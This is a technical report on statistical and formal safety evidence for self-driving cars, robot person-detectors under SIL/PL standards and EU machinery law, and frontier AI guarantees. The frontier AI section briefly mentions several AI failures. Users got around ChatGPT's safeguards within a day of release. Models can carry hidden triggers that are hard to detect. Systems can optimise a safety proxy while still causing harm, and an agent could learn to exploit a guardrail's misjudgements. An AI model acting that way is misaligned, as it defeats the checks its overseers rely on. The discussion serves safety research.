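Even a comparison with average drivers takes a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They treated each mile as a trial and applied the zero-failure rule:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If nobody died, this would show only that the cars are no worse than average. To estimate a fatality rate close to the average to within 20%, a developer would need enough miles to expect about 96 deaths, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. That is about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement over the average would take about 11 billion miles.

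If careful drivers cause deaths at half the average rate, the figure rises from 275 million miles to 550 million. For crashes that injure someone, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. It drove about 31 million of those miles from July to September. At that pace, the total would reach 275 million around the end of 2026, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing. If there had been no deaths in the 127 million miles, the upper bound on the fatality rate would be about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

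There have been deaths, however. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the US fatality rate also includes deaths that the other driver caused. Counting one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver. Waymo updates its software and expands to new cities, so its total combines the records of many versions in different conditions. If the count restarted after every update, it would never be finished, but counting all the miles equally would credit the latest version with miles that earlier versions drove. The developer has to show that an update hasn't made anything important worse, and replaying old logs can provide part of that evidence.

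### Waymo compared with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, does this for driving in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin through January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from reports that US law requires and uses human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas.

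| Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The researchers divided crashes into 11 types, and Waymo was not significantly worse in any of them.

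This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people than average human drivers would have in the same places. The evidence is weaker for serious injuries, because such crashes are rare. The interval is therefore wide, and the data are compatible with a reduction of only 39%. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet of average human drivers would have a 54% chance of causing none.

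The researchers worked for Waymo. Anyone can check the crash reports, but the human baseline is harder to verify. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers had to correct for missing reports, and too large a correction would exaggerate Waymo's advantage. This matters less for serious injuries, which people nearly always report. An error of 20% or 30% in the baseline also couldn't explain a 96% reduction.

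The comparison covers only the places where Waymo operated, so a company that starts operating in snowy cities or on motorways needs new evidence for them. The study also leaves out dangerous behaviour that did not lead to a crash.

### Mobileye's worst-case rule

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver assistance and automated driving systems, proposed avoiding most of this statistical work. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua noted that human driving causes about one death per million hours. They argued that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every software change.

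Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns common driving rules into formulas. A car must keep a safe distance from the one in front, must not cut in recklessly and must be careful where visibility is limited. It must give way when others fail to, even if it has the right of way, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

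d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The rear car keeps accelerating at a for its response time ρ, then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

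Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s²:

d = 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake. Mobileye's researchers proved that if every car follows the rules, there are no collisions. If some cars break them, a car that follows the rules may still be in a collision but won't be to blame. The researchers accept this limit because a car surrounded by others can't guarantee its safety if one of them swerves.

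The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The car knows the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it.
- The front car can't slow down faster than b_max. If it hits a fallen tree and stops almost instantly, the rear car would have needed about 139 metres.
- The rear car can always brake at b_min. If the road is slippery and it can manage only 3 m/s², it will hit the stopped front car at about 57 km/h, despite having kept the required 83 metres.

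Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the effects of friction, slopes and other variations in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. A car that assumes the worst value for every condition at once needs such large gaps that other drivers will keep filling them. They suggested dividing the operating domain into small sets of conditions, each with its own limits, so that a car on a dry, level road doesn't have to drive as if it were on ice. This requires the car to recognise which set of conditions it is in.

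Mobileye responds to complaints about the parameters by saying that they are explicit, so regulators can debate them and choose the balance between caution and traffic flow. This is an advantage over a network whose following distance results from training. For perception, Mobileye still relies on statistics. It proposes separate sensing systems with roughly independent errors, so that each needs far less test data than the whole system would. Like the JRC's division of the criterion, this requires evidence of independence. RSS therefore removes most of the need for statistical evidence about driving decisions, but not about perception.

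European law already contains a small worst-case rule of this kind. When another vehicle cuts in, a fully automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold that depends on their relative speed. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold for a vehicle with belted passengers is

16.7 / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2 = 1.64 seconds

The regulation assumes braking at 6 m/s², a delay of 0.1 seconds and another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking. The requirement applies in any weather, provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. Under the 2026 amendment, a car that parks itself at no more than 30 km/h must avoid colliding with anything in its path. The same law therefore limits the rate of fatalities but prohibits some collisions however rarely they occur.

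### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while children were getting off. US states require drivers to stop in this situation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month. It concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were driving another two million each week. A long record is reassuring about an injury rate because it makes the estimate more precise, but NHTSA had good reason to treat the mileage as many more chances for the same fault to recur.

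The school district in Austin then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Some of these incidents occurred after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles for the software fault. The district reported further cases, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

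No one was hurt in the reported incidents, so they had no effect on Waymo's injury rate. Even one injured child would have added less than 0.01 injuries per million miles. Waymo's safety chief pointed to the low rate of pedestrian injuries when he announced the recall but accepted that the cars should behave better. US law lets NHTSA seek a recall for any defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, so the agency didn't have to show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers.

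### Is a lower average enough?

A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and later work that a positive balance of risks isn't sufficient.

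One of his objections is about who bears the risk. If replacing human drivers with automated cars cut a city's yearly vehicle occupant deaths from 80 to 20 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 40, total deaths would fall by 40%. But the risk to pedestrians would double, and they have not agreed to the exchange. Waymo's results by crash type are a good answer to this objection for its own fleet, because pedestrians were among those who benefited most. They don't rule out a higher risk for a smaller group that the study doesn't report separately, such as children near school buses.

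Koopman also argues that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A court doesn't excuse someone who runs a red light because they have driven safely for 20 years, and a manufacturer shouldn't be able to excuse reckless behaviour by pointing to crashes it prevented elsewhere. In a fleet, such faults also repeat from car to car. Finally, he objects to claims that automated cars already save lives, because companies have too few miles of driving data to estimate a fatality rate.

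The strongest reply is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves modelled many possible futures and found that allowing automated cars when they are only 10% safer than human drivers usually saves more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Their model assumes that the cars improve and that the public continues to accept them. A few shocking failures could weaken that acceptance, so even someone who cares only about total deaths has a practical reason to take Koopman's objections seriously.

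A regulator can require a lower average risk and still treat a recurring, avoidable danger as a defect, but it needs more than one acceptance criterion to do both. Koopman doesn't want regulators to ignore average risk, and Waymo could correct its behaviour around school buses without withdrawing cars that were preventing injuries.

### What approvals have relied on

Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. The regulation's guidance on avoidable collisions includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. The system should avoid any collision with a car cutting in that this driver could have avoided, which is a fixed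 benchmark for each scenario rather than a probability that the vehicle stays safe.

Waymo didn't need federal approval of its driving software before putting cars on US roads. California requires permits, but its regulators didn't require applicants to show by sampling that their collision probability was below a set maximum.

No publicly documented approval of an automated vehicle relies on a sampled reachability certificate. The JRC's guidance comes closest to allowing one, since a manufacturer could submit sampled closed-loop simulations as part of its evidence on the remaining risk. Under the same EU regulation, the manufacturer would still have to pass the fixed collision tests, undergo an audit of its safety management and report what happens on the road.

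## Robots and machinery: dangerous failure rates and proven-in-use claims

Standards set the hourly failure rates that industrial robots must meet, whereas makers of automated vehicles can propose their own acceptance criteria. These rates apply to safety functions, the parts of a control system that protect people, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close. A safety function's dangerous failure rate is the number of failures per hour that leave it unable to protect people. For most robots the limit is about one such failure per million hours, a rate that a large fleet can test. Statistical evidence is therefore more likely to show that a learned component meets its target in a robot than in an aircraft.

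### Safety integrity levels and performance levels

The general standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 62061 applies the first three to machinery. Many machine builders use ISO 13849 instead, which has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. The hourly ranges line up:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
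| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 (IEC 61508 only) | None |

The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes SIL 2 as at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. A robot running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours, but a fleet of 1,000 at that limit would have a dangerous failure about every six weeks.

The limit covers the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes. Engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of all the components, as Schneider Electric explains, so no single component's rate can be as high as the limit. If the controller and brakes of a SIL 2 function together account for 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the sensor has to stay below 7 × 10⁻⁷.

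IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions needed at most once a year. It limits the chance that such a function fails when needed, which at SIL 2 must be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

### What ISO 10218 requires of a robot

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition required PL d for safety-related control functions generally, with an architecture called category 3, in which a single fault doesn't disable the function. The 2025 edition largely abandons this blanket rule, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, lists almost every conceivable safety function with a default level. For example:

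| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that a protective device, such as a light curtain, is meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. Part 1 also creates a class of robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only PL b.

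Two of the standard's methods for working without a fence make very different demands on perception. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person but must stay within limits on pressure and force. A learned controller can steer the arm badly without causing serious injury, as long as a separate safety function enforces those limits. Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it, so something has to detect the person. A neural network that does this is part of a protective stop, for which the default level is PL d.

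### Random faults, design faults and missed people

As with cars under ISO 26262, the hourly rate covers only random hardware faults. Pilz's *IEC 62061* states the limits as probabilities of dangerous random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks or a sensor that burns out.

The engineering company ABB explains that a safety function reaches a SIL only if it also meets two other conditions. The first concerns its architecture. Under the rules that Pilz summarises, a device in which 60% to 90% of failures are harmless or detected is limited to SIL 1 if a single fault can disable it, but can reach SIL 2 if it tolerates one fault. The second concerns systematic failures, which engineers address in how they specify, design and test the function. IEC 61508 lists methods for this and recommends more of them at higher SILs, but Kaindl and Kramer note that it doesn't require a failure probability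 for software. A "SIL 2" label therefore combines a calculated hardware failure rate with a judgement that the developer used suitable methods, and the software may have no measured failure rate.

When a camera-based neural network fails to detect a crouching worker, the error fits neither part of this scheme, much as the errors of Paul and colleagues' runway network fitted neither of the FAA's categories. The cause may be neither wear nor a coding error. An assessor could class the error as a systematic fault, because training is a design activity, but the listed methods target mistakes in requirements and code. IEC 61508 recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults during operation at SIL 2 and above, but that advice isn't about perception.

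Conventional sensors also have detection limits, but engineers can test them against a physical worst case. For example, makers test safety laser scanners on a dark target that reflects only about 1.8% of the light. A scanner that detects this target should also detect a leg in brighter clothing at the same distance. Neural networks have no single hardest test image. A network may recognise someone in black overalls but miss someone in a bright jacket who is carrying a large box.

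### From missed pictures to failures per hour

Developers usually report how often a detector misses a person in a single picture. To compare this with a SIL, they have to convert it into dangerous failures per hour.

Suppose a camera above a robot takes ten pictures a second, and the network misses a visible person in 1% of them. People walk up to the robot 20 times an hour. The engineers have set the separation distance with half a second to spare, so the robot stops in time if the network detects the person in any of the first five pictures.

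1. If misses are independent, the chance of missing all five pictures is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per approach.
2. With 20 approaches an hour, the dangerous failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 500 times better than the SIL 2 limit.
3. In reality, a person who is hard to see in one picture is usually hard to see in the next. Suppose that after a miss, the network has a 90% chance of missing the next picture too. The chance of missing all five is then 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.66%.
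4. The dangerous failure rate is now 20 × 0.0066 = 0.13 per hour, or about one failure in every eight-hour shift.

The network misses 1% of pictures in both cases, but correlation makes the hourly failure rate about 66 million times higher. The safety function has failed even if the arm is on the other side of the cell and injures no one.

Allowing more time helps much less than it would if misses were independent. With one second, the network would have to miss ten pictures in a row, but the rate would fall only to 0.08 per hour. The extra half second would also add 0.8 metres to the separation distance, at the walking speed of 1.6 metres per second that engineers commonly assume.

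The network's hourly rate of dangerous failures also depends on how often people approach the robot, because it can miss a person only when one is there. Doubling the number of approaches doubles the rate. A sensor's burnout rate, by contrast, is mostly a property of the device, since a burnt-out sensor counts as a dangerous failure whether or not anyone is nearby. If someone approached the robot only once a year, the same 0.66% would fall within the SIL 2 range on the standard's scale for rare demands. An hourly rate for a learned detector is therefore misleading unless the manufacturer also states how often people may approach.

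To stay below 10⁻⁶ failures per hour with 20 approaches an hour, the network may fail in at most one approach in 20 million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 60 million approaches without a failure, by the zero-failure rule. A test rig that stages one approach every ten seconds would need 19 years, and 100 rigs would need about ten weeks. But if the same 200 volunteers made all the approaches, the result would be weak evidence of how well the network detects people who look different from them. Testing 200 randomly chosen people without a failure shows, at the same confidence, only that the network consistently misses at most 1.5% of people.

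### What "proven in use" requires

Developers can also collect approaches from robots that are already working. IEC 61508 allows a component's operating record to stand in for evidence about how it was designed. It calls such a component "proven in use", and the claim has to meet these conditions:

- The component has a clearly limited function, and the record comes from one specific version and configuration of it.
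- The earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones, or close enough.
- The record is long enough to show that the component did not exceed the permitted dangerous failure rate.
- The record counts only operation in which someone would have detected and reported every failure.

For a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence, the third condition requires

T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

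without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots would get there after 3,000 hours each, which is about 18 weeks of running day and night or a year and a half on a single shift. For SIL 3 it would take 30 million hours, and a confidence of 99% would raise the SIL 2 figure to 4.6 million. These are large numbers, but they are a thousandth of the 3 billion hours that the same calculation gives for catastrophic failures in aircraft.

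An annex to IEC 61508 describes this kind of calculation for software. Kaindl and Kramer give the example of a program built using SIL 1 methods that later qualifies for SIL 2 through successful operation. The annex is only informative, so an assessor doesn't have to accept the argument.

The condition on detecting failures is the hardest for a learned detector to meet. When a robot fails to detect a person, it doesn't register the miss, and if the person walks away unhurt, nobody reports it. Suppose only one dangerous miss in ten leads to contact, and the operator records only contacts. Three million hours without a recorded contact then support an upper limit on the dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour instead of 10⁻⁶, because dangerous misses are ten times as frequent as recorded contacts.

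A second sensor can solve much of this problem. The developer can install the network on robots that a certified laser scanner already protects, and log every approach that the scanner detects and the network misses. Nobody depends on the network during this time, so the developer can collect millions of hours without adding to the risk. But a typical scanner scans only a flat plane near the floor, so the log will omit cases where the network missed an arm reaching over a table, which may be the situation the camera was meant to cover.

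### Retraining and new sites

On a strict reading, each retrained network is a new version whose operating record starts from zero. Kaindl and Kramer describe the statistical approach as applying to software that has not changed at all. If a developer retrains the network every three months, each version can run for at most about 2,200 hours per robot. To reach 3 million hours in that time, the developer would need about 1,400 robots running day and night, and would replace the version as soon as it qualified.

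When conventional software changes, engineers can sometimes keep part of its operating record as evidence by showing which functions the change affects. Retraining a network can alter its output for any image, so engineers can't treat most of the old record as unaffected. The same is true of changing the camera or its lens.

Developers can still reuse the data if they have stored the pictures from every approach and kept them out of training. They can run the new network on those pictures and count the misses. This works better here than when car developers replay old drives, because the pictures that matter come from before the robot reacts, and how a person walked up to the machine doesn't depend much on which network was running. However, even a replay with no misses is only a test result. It would support approval, but the new version would still need an operating record to be proven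 in use.

The old record counts fully at a new site only if approaches there resemble those at the old sites, a condition called exchangeability. Suppose the only difference is that people wear dark clothing five times as often at the new site. The ratio bound for mismatched conditions then allows a failure rate up to five times higher. A record that supported 10⁻⁶ per hour would support only 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is PL b instead of PL d. The developer could keep the PL d claim by collecting 15 million hours at the old sites. If the new site has something the old ones never had, such as people on electric scooters, no number of hours at the old sites would be enough to support the claim.

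A single dangerous failure raises the required 3 million hours to 4.7 million, provided the developer leaves the network unchanged. That is hard to justify if the cause is known and would recur, but fixing the network creates a new version. A dangerous failure also defeats an argument based on conservative Bayesian inference.

### What assessors have certified

Several camera systems have reached the levels that robots need, but they did not have to recognise people. SafetyEYE, from the German company Pilz, used three cameras to detect objects entering zones around a machine, and was suitable for functions up to SIL 2 and PL d. SICK's safeVisionary2, a camera that measures distance by timing reflected light, reached PL c. Veo Robotics' FreeMove is a speed-and-separation system that uses several 3D sensors. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, certified it to PL d with a category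 3 architecture.

All three rely on geometry. FreeMove, for example, works out which parts of the workspace are occupied and treats any space it can't see or account for as possibly containing a person. This causes unnecessary stops, but it means the designer doesn't need a network that can tell a person from a pallet. Assessors can test such systems with physical objects of known size and brightness, as they do with laser scanners. The certificates are therefore good evidence that 3D sensing can meet PL d, but weak evidence about learned perception.

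Many mobile robots use neural networks, but outside the safety function. The network plans a path around people, and a safety laser scanner stops the robot if something comes too close. If the network misses someone, the robot may stop abruptly instead of steering around them. The manufacturer can therefore use any network, but in an emergency the robot detects only what the scanner detects. It is unclear whether any assessor has certified a learned detector that performs a PL d safety function by itself.

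The lack of well-known refusals is weak evidence about how often assessors refuse certification, because certification is confidential and a manufacturer that expects to fail can withdraw its application or move the network outside the safety function. In the EU, assessors have to report refusals to the authority that appointed them and share negative results with other assessors of similar products, but they don't have to publish either.

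ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes these arrangements. Its usage levels separate AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI that only helps engineers develop one, and AI outside the safety function that may or may not be able to influence it. It also sorts the technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can satisfy existing safety standards.
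- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that give the required properties.
- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small network might belong to Class I if it has only a few inputs and engineers can check it completely. A manufacturer would have to argue that a person-detector belongs to Class II, which depends on whether an assessor accepts the additional methods. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned the TS 22440 series to follow it, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. In Europe, even a finished technical specification would not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard. Manufacturers who follow a harmonised standard gain a presumption that their product meets the law.

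### European machinery rules from January 2027

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state. If the learned system is built into a machine, the notified body has to assess only that system.

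The regulation justifies compulsory assessment partly by the uncertainty in methods for assessing the risks of new technologies. That uncertainty applies to learned person-detectors, so the law relies on expert judgement where no failure rate has been measured.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after the sale. The testing company Intertek argues that a network with fixed parameters may also qualify if its developers trained it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from this broader reading. The regulation's references to a machine's "learning phase" fit the narrower reading better but don't rule out the broader one.

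For person-detectors, the answer may make little practical difference at first. They are also on a second list, and manufacturers of products on that list can assess their own products only if they fully apply harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body too, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. At that meeting in April, participants were concerned that existing standards only partly covered the new requirements and that guidance on AI was still pending. The Commission's guide to the regulation was also unfinished, and it will not be binding.

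The regulation requires that errors in a control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, but it sets no failure rates. A detector that sometimes misses people cannot literally meet this requirement. If an objective can't be met with the current state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A notified body therefore has to decide what is close enough, and the hourly failure rates in ISO 13849 and ISO 10218 are an obvious benchmark. The European Commission listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which expires in January.

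The regulation also restricts learning in service. A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Systems with self-evolving behaviour must record data about their safety-related decisions, and manufacturers must keep the data for a year. These logs could support a proven-in-use claim, but robots on a single shift would take a year and a half to reach 3,000 hours, so a manufacturer that deleted its logs after a year would lose part of the record.

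Retraining has different consequences under the regulation and under IEC 61508. Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's legal responsibilities. A change is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain additional protective measures. If the manufacturer planned from the start to retrain the network every three months, the updates are not substantial modifications, but the manufacturer must tell any notified body that certified the design about changes that could affect its conformity. Under IEC 61508, each update, even a planned one, starts a new operating record.

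In July 2026, the EU exempted machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation has become the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The third-party assessment still starts in January 2027 as planned.

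The omnibus could also make evidence easier to collect. Member states may now let developers test high-risk AI in machinery under real conditions before it goes on sale, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The developer and the authority must first agree on a test plan. In such a trial, a network could run alongside a certified scanner and accumulate operating hours before anyone relied on it.

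Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, developers can follow those written for the AI Act and gain a presumption that they meet the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* predicts that the European Commission will request separate standards for machinery. Those standards will need to measure how often a system fails dangerously, because the accuracy that the AI Act requires developers to declare does not show this. In the worked example, developers would declare for both detectors that they find people in 99% of pictures, but one detector would fail dangerously once in about 57,000 years and the other once a shift.

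## Whether guarantees for frontier AI must be probabilistic

Failure is harder to define for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, than for a robot's person-detector, which has one job. People use the same frontier model to write software, ask about medicines and operate other programs, so a failure could be anything from a wrong date to usable instructions for a nerve agent. Some researchers who want guarantees for such models expect the guarantees to be probabilistic, but they disagree about what the probability should describe. Others insist on exact proof.

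### Three obstacles to an exact guarantee

An exact guarantee would be that a model never causes harm, but nobody can write that requirement down completely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could use a simpler measure that usually tracks harm, but a capable system that optimises for it may find outputs that score as safe and still cause harm, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

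Nobody has an exact model of the world, because it would have to include people. Frontier AI networks are also too large to check exhaustively. *Reluplex* could not settle some properties of networks with 300 units, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons.

These obstacles don't by themselves require a probabilistic guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers could describe human behaviour as a set of possibilities, without saying how likely each is, and check that the system is safe for all of them. But almost any useful answer could lead to harm if the reader behaves strangely enough, just as some sequence of accelerations will defeat almost any collision avoidance system. Anyone who approves a useful system therefore has to dismiss some behaviour as too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability.

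The argument also applies only to harm in the outside world. In another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI model translates a program into another programming language, and a verifier checks that both versions do the same thing. Programming languages have exact rules, so this proof can be exact even if nobody understands the model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that each have three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally, society would choose the acceptable level of risk through public deliberation.

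They rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to random variations on a template |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, at level 5 using the model's internal states |
| 6–8 | Uses methods that would eventually cover every input, at level 8 with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
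| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read |

In their view, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. The sampled bounds in earlier sections fit best at level 3, with statistics added. A level 9 bound is more like the 6% limit that Katz and colleagues proved for near collisions. It covers every situation in the world model, not just those a tester samples, but it can be no more accurate than the world model's probabilities.

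Dalrymple and colleagues have good reasons to want more than tests. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker could also hide a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to detect. And if powerful AI changes the world, it will create situations that no tester has sampled.

A proof inherits the world model's errors, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple allowance for them. If the world model is wrong with probability at most w at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

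(1 − w)ⁿ

If w is one in a million and an AI agent takes one step a second, the guarantee is about 92% for a day but only 7.5% for a 30-day month. The true figure may be much higher, because many errors in a world model are harmless, but this calculation can't show that.

Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, fairly, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that could go wrong. People may also be unable to inspect the planner's model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves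 doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound on the probability of harm that holds when nobody knows which world model is right. They consider a set of models that includes the right one. Averaging the models' predictions can understate the risk, because the wrong models can outweigh the right one. The highest probability of harm that any model predicts is an upper bound, since the right model's prediction is among those compared.

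To make this less extreme, the method uses data to update the probability of each theory and drops the least plausible ones. A theory stays on the list if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. The theorem requires α to be less than β times the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. The highest prediction on the list is then a valid upper bound at every step, with probability at least 1−β. (Bengio and colleagues write δ for β.)

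For example, suppose there are three theories, all equally probable at first, and the data change their probabilities as follows:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Predicted probability of harm from an action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

The average prediction is 2.3%. With β = 5%, α has to be below 1.7%, so theory C stays on the list and the bound is 40%. A developer could exclude theory C by setting α to 10%, which would lower the bound to 1%. But the theorem would then support that bound with a probability of just under 70%.

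This method also requires the true theory to be one of the candidates, whereas engineers can use the zero-failure rule without any theory of how a system works. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include the true theory, but it also leads to more caution. With a million equally probable theories and the same β, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the method would keep theories that the data had made very unlikely.

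Bengio and colleagues tested their method in a small simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Higher rewards are better, but a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. The agent starts by treating 1,024 descriptions of how rewards work as equally probable, and a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of an explosion is too high. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. A guarantee with β = 5% would need α below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious.

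The limit for each action also has to reflect how many actions the agent will take. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

Bengio and colleagues present the method as a starting point and list several unsolved problems. For a realistic system, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and β would not account for its errors. The agent might also learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

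### The case for exact proof

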